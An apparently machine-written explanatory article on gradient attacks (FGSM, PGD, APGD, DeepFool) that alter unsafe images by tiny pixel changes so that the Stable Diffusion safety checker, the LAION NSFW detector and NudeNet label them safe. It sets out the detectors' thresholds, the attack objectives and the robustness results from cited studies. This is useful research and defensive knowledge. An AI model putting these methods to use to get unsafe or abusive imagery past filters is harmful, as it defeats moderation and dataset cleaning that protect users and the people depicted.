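# Gradient attacks on image safety detectors: small pixel changes that hide unsafe content from CLIP-based checkers, NudeNet and the LAION NSFW detector

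## How image safety detectors reach a decision

An image safety detector is a machine-learning model that labels a picture safe or unsafe. Websites, developers of image generators and compilers of training data use detectors because they have too many pictures for people to check. Many publicly available detectors look mainly for nudity and sexual content. A gradient attack uses the detector's gradient, a calculation of how changing each pixel would affect the detector's output, to make very small changes to an unsafe picture. The detector then labels the picture safe, though it looks the same to a person.

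Three detectors appear often in research on these attacks: the safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the open-source package NudeNet, and the "not safe for work" (NSFW) detector from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image datasets. They classify images in different ways, and those differences determine what an attacker has to calculate.

### Where detectors run

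Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, generates images from written descriptions. Its safety checker inspects each image after generation and before the user sees it. If the checker flags an image, the user gets a black image instead.

Social-media companies run detectors on uploads, but outsiders cannot test these directly because the models are proprietary and work alongside human moderators. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, used public detectors, including NudeNet, as stand-ins, assuming that the commercial models use similar technology. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes their evidence about upload filters indirect.

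LAION uses its NSFW detector to clean training datasets. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions collected from the web, and developers train image generators on it. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report that after links to child sexual abuse material turned up in the dataset, LAION removed links that matched digital fingerprints of known material. It also ran its NSFW detector, which filtered out 176 million images, about 3% of the total. An unsafe image that a generator's checker misses affects one user, but one that slips into a dataset can end up in the training of many later models. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* is the same model, packaged for people who filter their own image collections.

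Researchers also use detectors to measure how safe image generators are. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), papers on image generators commonly count a picture as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16, a detector of "morally negative" images, flags it. A detector's mistakes therefore affect the safety claims these papers publish.

### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

A computer represents a colour picture as a grid of brightness values. The most important network for the detectors below takes pictures 224 pixels square, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Raw pixel values are a poor basis for comparing content because a slight shift of the camera changes most of them, even though the scene is the same.

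An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text. Here the list has 768 entries, 1/196 of the number of pixel values in the image. Training has pushed the embeddings of similar content close together, so an embedding's meaning comes from its position relative to other embeddings, and no single entry stands for "person" or "beach".

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a pair of such networks. An image encoder, usually written φ, converts a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, ψ, does the same for a sentence. Both lists have the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions. Each training step adjusts both networks to make a picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other pictures' captions. After training,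 the embedding of the text "a photo of a dog" is closer to the embeddings of dog pictures than to those of car pictures, and the same holds for many other subjects that nobody labelled by hand.

The usual measure of "nearer" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_D b_D) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here D is the number of entries in each list, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For a and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, the numerator is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. For a and (6, 8), the similarity is exactly 1, because it depends only on direction and (6, 8) points the same way as a, though it is twice as long.

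Cosine similarity can be used to classify images without training a new model. As Croce and colleagues explain, one writes each candidate label as a sentence, embeds the sentences, and gives the image the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. The Stable Diffusion checker adapts this method.

### The Stable Diffusion checker: 17 concepts and 17 thresholds

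Stable Diffusion came with the checker's code but almost no explanation of it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the procedure from the public repository. The checker first rescales the finished picture to match the images on which OpenAI trained CLIP. It then uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP models, to convert the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. Finally, it calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 concept embeddings, which are stored outputs of CLIP's text encoder for short phrases about sex and nudity.

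Each concept has its own threshold. Write φ(x) for the embedding of picture x, cᵢ for the i-th concept embedding and τᵢ for its threshold. The rule is then:

flag x if cos(φ(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for at least one i from 1 to 17

One match is enough to block the picture, and to pass, a picture has to stay at or below all 17 thresholds. The same rule fits into a single number, the largest margin by which the picture exceeds any threshold:

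m(x) = maxᵢ [cos(φ(x), cᵢ) − τᵢ], and the checker flags x if m(x) > 0

The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, which looks low for a scale that runs up to 1. In angles, the checker flags a picture whose embedding is within roughly 77 to 80 degrees of a concept. A classifier that picks the best of several labels only has to rank the similarities. The checker has no "safe" concept to rank against the unsafe ones, so its decisions depend on the thresholds its developers chose. Rando and colleagues found no documentation of the filter that would explain the choice.

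Three further embeddings represent "special care" concepts, all of which Rando and colleagues found to describe children. A match with one of them does not block a picture by itself, but it lowers the 17 ordinary thresholds by 0.01, which makes the checker stricter about sexual content. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two ordinary concepts, that a picture has similarities of 0.185 and 0.170, against thresholds of 0.19 and 0.21. Both similarities are below their thresholds, so the picture passes. A special-care match lowers the thresholds to 0.18 and 0.20. The first similarity now exceeds its threshold, so the checker blocks the picture. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix reverses the rule and applies the 0.01 adjustment to pictures that do not match. Their main text describes the rule given here, which is the only version that makes the checker stricter when a picture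 matches.) The three extra concepts explain why some papers, including UnsafeBench, report that the checker has 20 concepts.

The developers published the concepts only as lists of numbers, without the phrases they represent. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases by embedding long lists of candidate words and looking for exact matches. All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity. The checker therefore cannot flag violence or gore, and its accuracy is meaningful only for sexual content.

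Comparing images with concepts also produces some odd false alarms. When Rando and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15, none of them explicit. It blocked none when the same prompt used Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. Some abstract images also triggered it. CLIP's embeddings reflect associations learned from web captions, so an image's closeness to a concept is only indirect evidence that the image shows it.

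### The LAION detector: a trained classifier on CLIP embeddings

Like the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector starts with a 768-number embedding from CLIP ViT-L/14. It then feeds the embedding to a small neural network trained on examples, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker compares the embedding with phrases. According to *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022), the network estimates a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW.

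The layout of this small network is visible in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a reimplementation. It first standardises the 768 entries with a stored mean and variance. Four layers follow, which turn 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256 and finally a single number z. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. Between layers, a function known as ReLU replaces negative values by zero, without which the four layers would collapse into one weighted sum. At the end a sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

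score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88 and a z of −2 about 0.12. Counting the weights layer by layer gives about 214,000 for the whole classifier, which is tiny by the standards of modern networks. With h for the small network, including its sigmoid, and t for a threshold, the rule is:

flag x if h(φ(x)) > t

The user chooses the value of t, so two organisations can run the same detector and filter out quite different sets of images. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores from their own data before choosing a value.

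Croce and colleagues put the training set at 240,000 samples. Schuhmann advises against using it as a test set because people did not check all of its labels by hand; a separate, hand-labelled set serves that purpose. Unlike a checker that relies on fixed phrases, a classifier trained on examples can weigh all 768 entries in whatever combination separates the two classes, including combinations that no word describes. But its only input is the CLIP embedding of the picture, so anything that changes the embedding can change its decision. The same is true of the Stable Diffusion checker, which uses the same encoder.

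### NudeNet: trained directly on labelled images

NudeNet's developer, notAI-tech, trained networks on labelled images, so a single network maps pixels to output without CLIP, captions or concept embeddings. The type of output depends on the version, and the literature is confusing on this point.

Version 2.0.3 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* contains two separate models. One is a binary classifier, which returns a probability for "safe" and a probability for "unsafe". The other finds body parts: it draws boxes on the picture and gives each box a label and a score. By version 3.4.2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, the documentation covers only the body-part model. The newer networks come from the YOLOv8 family of object finders, in a small variant for pictures of 320 by 320 pixels and a medium one for 640 by 640, with 18 possible labels. Several of the labels, such as a face or covered feet, are harmless.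 The package returns a list of boxes and no verdict, so the user has to decide which labels count as unsafe and how high a score must be:

flag x if any box with a label from the chosen list has a score above t

Two studies that report results for "NudeNet" may therefore have tested different networks under different rules. Qu and colleagues used the binary classifier, which places their experiment in the 2.x line. They describe it as Xception, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture). Riccio and colleagues also tested a binary classifier but describe it as ResNet50, another convolutional network. They list 6 September 2023 as the date they last accessed NudeNet's repository. The release list on piwheels' *nudenet* page dates the last 2.x version to February 2021 and the first 3.x versions to 8 September 2023. Both groups therefore very probably ran 2.x,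 and at least one description of the architecture is wrong.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up between the two models in the package. Early NudeNet body-part code, shown on the security company Snyk's site, loads a file with "resnet50" in its name. This is only a hint, but the training data also suggest a mix-up. Both studies say the classifier was trained on 160,000 automatically labelled images, while notAI-tech gives that figure for the second version of the body-part model. For the numbers below, it is safest to assume that UnsafeBench measured the 2.x binary classifier and that its results do not apply to the YOLO-based versions.

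### Accuracy without an attack

Judging an attack on a detector requires knowing how accurate the detector is without one. UnsafeBench offers the most direct comparison because it tests all three detectors on the same images. Qu and colleagues collected real images from LAION-5B and AI-generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery, and labelled them by hand. After discarding unusable images, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones, in 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content.

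They report F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are unsafe, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate but catches no unsafe pictures, so its F1 is 0. A detector that flags 100 pictures, 80 of them correctly, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. Perfect precision with a recall of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.67, below their ordinary average of 0.75.

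GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that has since been superseded, had the highest overall score in the study on sexual content.

| Detector | All images | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet (binary classifier) | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |

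If false alarms and misses were equally frequent, an F1 of 0.785 would mean that the checker missed a little over a fifth of the unsafe pictures, even without an attack.

All three detectors did worse on AI-generated pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute this largely to training data, because notAI-tech and LAION trained their models on real photographs, while generated pictures more often have an artistic style or an unusual layout. A fourth detector in their study, trained only on generated images, supports this explanation, since it scored higher on those (0.815) than on real ones (0.692). The explanation fits the Stable Diffusion checker less well, because that checker was built without labelled photographs and its score still dropped as much as that of LAION's detector. The weakness may come from CLIP itself, but the benchmark does not separate the two possibilities.

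Detectors score much higher on other test sets. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, measured an F1 of 0.939 for the Stable Diffusion checker, averaged over the safe and the adult class of an older dataset. (Their "LAION Safety Checker" is a different model from the LAION detector described above and has five classes, so its scores don't apply to that detector.) Croce and colleagues found that LAION's detector labelled 98.2% of safe and 99.6% of unsafe pictures correctly. With equal numbers of each, that gives an F1 of about 0.99, against 0.738 for the same detector in UnsafeBench. Croce and colleagues drew their pictures from a "neutral" and a pornographic category and left out the suggestive ones in between. Akyon and Temizel note that scores on the older datasets are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish one model from another.

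Borderline images are the hardest to classify, and people disagree about them too. Across all categories of UnsafeBench, the annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which conventionally counts as moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies also differ on whether nudity in art is unsafe. Riccio and colleagues treat every artistic nude as safe. On that assumption, NudeNet wrongly flagged 34.7% of 143 contemporary works that social-media platforms had censored and 8.0% of 3,173 works from the online collection WikiArt. It also flagged 95.8% of a set of pornographic pictures. Qu and colleagues apply their definition of unsafe content regardless of artistic form, so flagging a painted nude can be correct in their study but an error in Riccio's. The F1 figures are therefore best read as a ranking of detectors on one set of images under one definition, and a detector's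 score may differ under other conditions.

### Adversarial examples, white-box and grey-box attacks

The mistakes described so far happen without anyone trying to cause them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small, calculated amount so that a model gets it wrong. A limit on the size of the change keeps the picture looking the same to a person. The calculation matters, because Qu and colleagues found that random noise within the same limit almost never changed the three detectors' labels.

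In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the full detector, including its weights and gradients. The gradient shows how much a slight change to each pixel value would raise or lower the detector's score. All three detectors can be downloaded, so white-box access is a realistic assumption.

In a grey-box attack, the attacker uses only part of the detector, such as its image encoder. Croce and colleagues tested LAION's detector this way, using CLIP's gradients without the small classifier on top. They consider this scenario realistic because many systems build on public encoders and keep the rest private. The original NudeNet classifier has no obvious split between public and private parts, because its encoder does not come from a public model like CLIP.

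## How gradients lower a detector's unsafe score

Every detector described so far compares one or more scores with thresholds, and a gradient attack must move those scores to the safe side. Researchers frame the search for a suitable pixel change as an optimization problem so they can use standard methods and compare results under the same limits.

### The optimization problem

Let x be an unsafe picture whose pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Let δ be a list of changes, one for each of the 150,528 values, and let s be the detector's unsafe score. The attack then solves:

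minimize s(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers choose its limit, the perturbation budget ε, so that the changes stay hard to see. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

Together, the two conditions give each pixel value its own interval. With ε = 0.01, a value of 0.500 can end up anywhere between 0.490 and 0.510, while a value of 0.995 must stay between 0.985 and 1. Changing one value by the full 0.01 leaves all the others free to change by 0.01 as well, which gives the attack much of its strength.

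The optimization problem uses the detector's score instead of its final label because the search has to measure whether each tiny change helps. Almost any such change raises or lowers the score slightly but leaves the label as "unsafe".

Qu and colleagues express the same problem as maximizing the detector's loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an unsafe picture, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the detector assigns to "unsafe". If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 2.30. With only two labels, moving away from "unsafe" is the same as moving towards "safe". This isn't true for general-purpose models that answer in words, because a model pushed away from one answer may produce a sentence unrelated to safety. For those models, Qu and colleagues therefore minimized the loss for the opposite label.

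### From cosine similarity back to the pixels

For the Stable Diffusion checker, the score depends on the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding z = φ(x) and a concept embedding c. Write ẑ = z/‖z‖ and ĉ = c/‖c‖ for the same two lists scaled to length 1. Then:

cos(z, c) = (z · ĉ) / ‖z‖

Both the numerator and the denominator depend on z. The gradient of z · ĉ with respect to z is ĉ, and the gradient of ‖z‖ is ẑ. The quotient rule gives:

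∇_z cos(z, c) = ĉ/‖z‖ − (z · ĉ) ẑ/‖z‖² = (ĉ − cos(z, c) ẑ) / ‖z‖

The term ĉ points towards the concept. Subtracting cos(z, c) ẑ removes the part of ĉ that lies along z, which would change only the length of z and not its angle to c. The resulting gradient is at a right angle to z and has length sin θ/‖z‖, where θ is the angle between z and c.

For the vectors in the earlier example, z = (3, 4) and c = (4, 3), the unit vectors are ẑ = (0.6, 0.8) and ĉ = (0.8, 0.6), and the similarity is 0.96. The gradient is therefore (0.224, −0.168)/5 = (0.0448, −0.0336), and its dot product with z is 0, as it should be. The gradient has length 0.056, so a step of length 1 in the opposite direction should lower the similarity by about 0.056. That step leads to (2.2, 4.6), where the similarity is 0.886. The actual drop of 0.074 is larger than the estimate because the estimate is exact only for infinitely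 small steps.

The Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds correspond to angles of 77 to 80 degrees, where sin θ is about 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The length sin θ/‖z‖ is therefore close to its maximum for a given ‖z‖, and near the checker's decision boundary cosine similarity responds almost as strongly as it can to a turn of the embedding. For example, if a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20, turning its embedding about 3 degrees directly away from the concept, from 75.5 to 78.5 degrees, lowers the similarity to the threshold.

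An attacker can change only pixels, however, and not the embedding itself. The chain rule connects the two:

∇ₓ s = Jᵀ ∇_z s

J is the table of all derivatives of embedding entries with respect to pixel values. It has 768 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 116 million entries, but backpropagation does not need to write out the full table. It starts with the gradient at the output and works backwards through the encoder, multiplying by the derivative of one layer at a time. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel value and takes an amount of computation comparable to running the network. Estimating the derivatives by changing one pixel value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs.

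Developers use backpropagation to adjust a network's weights during training. The attack keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the picture instead.

### Four objectives

The score s can take several forms, depending on how the detector works and how much of it the attacker has.

For a detector that compares pictures with phrases, the direct choice is to move away from the concept embeddings:

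minimize maxᵢ [cos(φ(x + δ), cᵢ) − τᵢ]

This is the margin m from the checker's decision rule, calculated for the changed picture. The calculation requires the encoder, the concept embeddings and the thresholds, which are all public for Stable Diffusion. The attacker does not need the unpublished phrases because the formula uses only their embeddings.

An attacker who has the encoder but not the rest of the detector can move the picture's embedding towards those of safe images. Croce and colleagues designed this attack for a detector that works by comparison with stored examples. Their detector holds 500 safe, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive pictures, and gives a new picture the label of the stored picture with the highest cosine similarity. The attacker does not know which pictures it holds, so the attack uses a separate set Y of 16 pictures from the target class. With φ̂ for an embedding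 scaled to length 1, it solves:

minimize Σ_{y ∈ Y} ‖φ̂(x + δ) − φ̂(y)‖²

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so minimizing the sum of the squared distances is the same as maximizing the sum of the 16 cosine similarities. That sum depends on the 16 safe embeddings only through their average, so the attack turns the picture's embedding towards the direction of that average.

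The same objective also works against LAION's detector, whose classifier takes only the CLIP embedding as input. But moving an embedding closer to those of 16 safe pictures doesn't guarantee a low unsafe score, and Croce and colleagues found that the classifier still labeled some of the altered pictures unsafe. When they attacked the encoder and classifier together, with the same budget, the detector labeled every unsafe picture safe.

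A third objective needs no example pictures at all. It moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximize ‖φ̂(x + δ) − φ̂(x)‖²

By the same identity, this minimizes the cosine similarity between the changed picture and the original. Croce and colleagues used it against a system that searches for other photographs of the same landmark. The attacker only needs to stop the system from finding matches, so any large movement of the embedding helps. The researchers did not test this objective on unsafe images, where the geometry suggests it would be less efficient. In the example above, turning the embedding 3 degrees directly away from the concept lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20. If the embedding turns in a direction unrelated to the concept, the similarity is 0.25 multiplied by the cosine of the turn, so reaching 0.20 takes about 37 degrees. The objective also does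 not prevent a turn towards the concept, which would raise the similarity.

At δ = 0 the similarity between the two embeddings is 1, its maximum, and the gradient formula gives (ẑ − ẑ)/‖z‖ = 0. With no gradient to follow from the unchanged picture, the search has to start from a slightly altered copy.

The fourth option is to lower the output of a trained classifier until it crosses the decision boundary:

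minimize h(φ(x + δ))

Here the backward pass runs through the small classifier h and then through the encoder, so the attacker needs the weights of both. NudeNet's binary classifier is a single network instead of these two parts. This objective is based directly on the quantity the detector uses, which the two substitutes only approximate.

| Objective | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
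| Away from concept embeddings | Encoder, concept embeddings, thresholds | Applies only to detectors that store concepts |
| Towards safe images | Encoder and a few safe pictures | The detector may still find the new embedding unsafe |
| Away from the picture's own embedding | Encoder | Nothing steers the embedding towards the safe side |
| Across the classifier's boundary | The full detector | Impossible to calculate if any part is private |

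### Why every concept has to fall below its threshold

The Stable Diffusion checker blocks a picture after a single match, so an attack fails if it suppresses 16 concepts but leaves the seventeenth slightly too high. In an invented example, two concepts have margins of +0.030 and −0.010. A change that moves them to −0.020 and +0.002 lowers their sum from +0.020 to −0.018, but the checker still blocks the picture because the second margin is now positive. The objective above therefore uses the maximum margin. Its gradient is that of the concept with the highest margin at that step, and this concept may change during the search.

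Seventeen conditions sound much harder to meet than one. How much harder they are depends on how similar the concepts are to one another. From the gradient formula, the dot product of the gradients for two concepts is:

∇cos(z, c₁) · ∇cos(z, c₂) = (ĉ₁ · ĉ₂ − cos(z, c₁) cos(z, c₂)) / ‖z‖²

If this number is positive, a small step away from the first concept also lowers the similarity to the second. Near the thresholds, both similarities are about 0.2 and their product is about 0.04, so they fall together whenever the two concepts have a cosine similarity to each other above roughly 0.04. All 17 concepts are phrases about sex or nudity, and CLIP usually gives related phrases far higher similarities than that. The 17 thresholds therefore probably act more like a few overlapping constraints than 17 separate ones. This is only a rough estimate, because small pixel changes cannot move an embedding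 equally well in every direction.

### FGSM: one step for every pixel

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the score as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels. With g for the gradient ∇ₓ s, the approximation is:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ = s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

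Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest possible term comes from δᵢ = −ε, and if gᵢ is negative, from δᵢ = +ε. For all pixel values at once:

δ = −ε · sign(g)

The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, a sum known as the L1 norm ‖g‖₁. (Goodfellow and colleagues write the step with a plus sign because they raise the loss.)

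For three pixel values with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, FGSM gives δ = (−0.01, +0.01, −0.01), which lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.01, would be (−0.01, +0.004, −0.002). It would lower the score by only 0.006 because it doesn't use all of the allowed change at the second and third values. Under the L∞ norm, even a pixel with a very small gradient should change by the full ε.

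For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the limit ε allows. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is large, but the digits were still readable. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, gave to an example picture. This took an ε of only 0.007, which equals the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

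### Aligned changes and random changes

A toy example shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a detector's score is a linear function of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. The gradient is 0.0001 at some inputs and −0.0001 at the rest, and each input can change by at most ε = 0.01. Changing one input by the full 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

FGSM chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects point the same way. The total is:

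150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.15

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Every pixel still changes by 0.01, so the altered picture contains as much noise as before, but about half the effects raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero. For independent effects of equal size, the typical distance from zero (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of their number:

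√150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0004

The aligned change is √150,528 ≈ 388 times as large. A random change would have to be 388 standard deviations from its average to match it, which will not happen no matter how many times someone repeats the experiment.

If an image scores 0.25 and the threshold is 0.20, the score must fall by 0.05 to reach the threshold. In this toy detector, an ε of about 0.0033 is enough, which is less than the 0.0039 between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

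The ratio of the aligned effect to the random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With three inputs, it would be only √3 ≈ 1.7. Doubling the height and width of the picture, with gradients of the same size, would quadruple the aligned effect to about 0.60 but only double the random one to about 0.0008. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form for a linear model. If the model has n weights with an average size of m, changing each input by at most ε can change the score by up to ε·m·n, so the effect grows with n even when ε stays fixed.

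The entries of a real gradient vary in size, which reduces the advantage over random noise. In general, the ratio is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which is at most 388, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the whole gradient were spread evenly over 1% of the inputs, the ratio would be about 39, still far more than random noise could make up for.

The toy example helps to explain why random noise hardly ever changed a label in the tests by Qu and colleagues. At ε = 0.01, each of the three detectors kept at least 99.9% of its correct labels on real photographs. A test with random noise therefore gives almost no information about how well a detector will resist a gradient attack. Training on noisy images also does little to protect a network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and FGSM still caused an error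 rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise.

### PGD and APGD: many small steps

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original picture. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that lowers the score at first may stop doing so before the pixels have moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

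x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓ s(x⁽ᵗ⁾))]

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection onto the nearest image that satisfies the constraints. For the L∞ norm, projection only requires clipping each pixel value to its allowed interval.

If a pixel value started at 0.500 and ε is 0.010, it must stay between 0.490 and 0.510. Suppose it has reached 0.507 and α is 0.004. If the gradient is negative, the next step raises the value to 0.511, and the projection brings it back to 0.510. If the gradient is positive at the following step, the value falls to 0.506. PGD can therefore reverse earlier changes, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

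The step size α affects the result. Large steps may jump back and forth across a low point, and small ones may not get far enough in the time available. A badly chosen step size is a problem for research on defences because it weakens the attack and makes the detector look stronger than it is.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps and checks progress at intervals. If too few steps since the last check have improved the score, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best picture found so far. It also carries over part of the previous movement into each new step to reduce zigzagging.

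Croce and colleagues, who used APGD throughout, checked whether longer searches would have found more errors. They had a version of CLIP, retrained to resist small perturbations, judge which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Its robust accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 steps. An attack that makes random changes and uses no gradients also found no further errors. These checks matter because a gradient search can get stuck, so a failed attack shows robustness only if there is reason to think the search was thorough.

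### DeepFool: the shortest way to the boundary

FGSM and PGD try to lower the score as far as the budget allows. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves a picture across the decision boundary. Let f be the score minus its threshold, so that the detector flags a picture if f is positive. If f is linear with gradient g, the smallest step to the boundary under the L∞ norm is:

δ = −(f(x) / ‖g‖₁) · sign(g)

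The perturbation δ changes the score by g · δ = −f(x), which puts the picture exactly on the boundary. The three-pixel gradient above has an L1 norm of 0.8, so with f(x) = 0.004, each pixel value moves by 0.004/0.8 = 0.005. This is half the change FGSM would make with ε = 0.01.

(The formula in Qu and colleagues' appendix has no minus sign and divides by the largest entry of the gradient instead of by ‖g‖₁. Even with the sign corrected, the pixels in this example would move by 0.008, past the boundary.)

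A deep network's score is not linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new picture until the label changes. The size of the total pixel change measures how close the original picture was to the boundary. DeepFool stops once the label changes, even if the budget allows a larger change, which puts it at a disadvantage when attacks are compared at a fixed budget. On real photographs with ε = 0.01, LAION's detector kept 42.3% of its correct labels under DeepFool but only 0.1% under PGD.

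### Where the linear picture fails

If a detector's score were exactly linear, FGSM would find the best change within the budget, so PGD could not improve on it. Comparing their results is therefore a simple test of how far a real detector departs from the toy example. Qu and colleagues ran both methods on real photographs that the detectors had labelled correctly, with ε = 0.01, one step for FGSM and at most 100 for PGD.

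The Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's detector each kept 60.3% of their correct labels after FGSM, but almost none after PGD. So for most of the pictures that withstood FGSM, a successful change existed within the budget, but the gradient at the original picture did not lead to it. Testing with FGSM alone would have made both detectors appear to resist most attacks.

NudeNet kept only 10.5% of its correct labels after FGSM, so a single step was enough to change most of them. Its score may be closer to linear over this range, or its test pictures may start closer to the decision boundary. The robust accuracy figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

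Several parts of the detectors make their scores non-linear. A cosine similarity cannot fall below −1, nor a probability below 0, so neither can keep falling at a constant rate. As the pixels change, some values inside LAION's classifier cross zero, and the gradient changes abruptly because the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Between these changes, a network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues centred their explanation of adversarial examples on near-linearity. They argued that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and that near-linearity also lets many small changes add up.

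Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one, while *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists it as one of several. An older explanation is that adversarial examples occupy small pockets of unusual inputs that almost never appear in a network's data, and a newer one attributes them to "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label in ordinary pictures but that tiny changes can reverse.

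The gap between FGSM and PGD is evidence against the simplest linear account, at least for the two CLIP-based detectors. PGD only requires the score to be roughly linear over each small step, with a gradient that can change direction between steps, and the gap does not rule out this weaker account.

A linear model that relies on many small weights will always be vulnerable to small pixel changes, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can, in principle, keep its output almost constant around each picture and still give different pictures different labels. Ordinary training does not require this, so developers have to add the requirement.

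## Perturbation budgets and what stays visible

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its perturbation budget, which consists of a measure of change and a limit on it, ε. Both affect the result, and even a resistant model fails if the attack may change the picture enough. Croce and colleagues checked this on an encoder they had retrained to withstand small perturbations, and its robust accuracy eventually fell to zero as they raised ε.

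### The L∞ and L2 norms

The main alternative to the L∞ norm, which looks only at the largest change, is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the list of changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

In an image with only four pixel values, changing every value by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02. Changing only one value, by 0.02, gives the same L2 norm but doubles the L∞ norm to 0.02. An L2 budget of 0.02 therefore allows both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.01 allows only the first.

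For n pixel values, the two norms obey:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 norm is at most twice the L∞ norm for four values, but it can be up to 388 times as large for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture. No fixed factor therefore converts one norm to the other.

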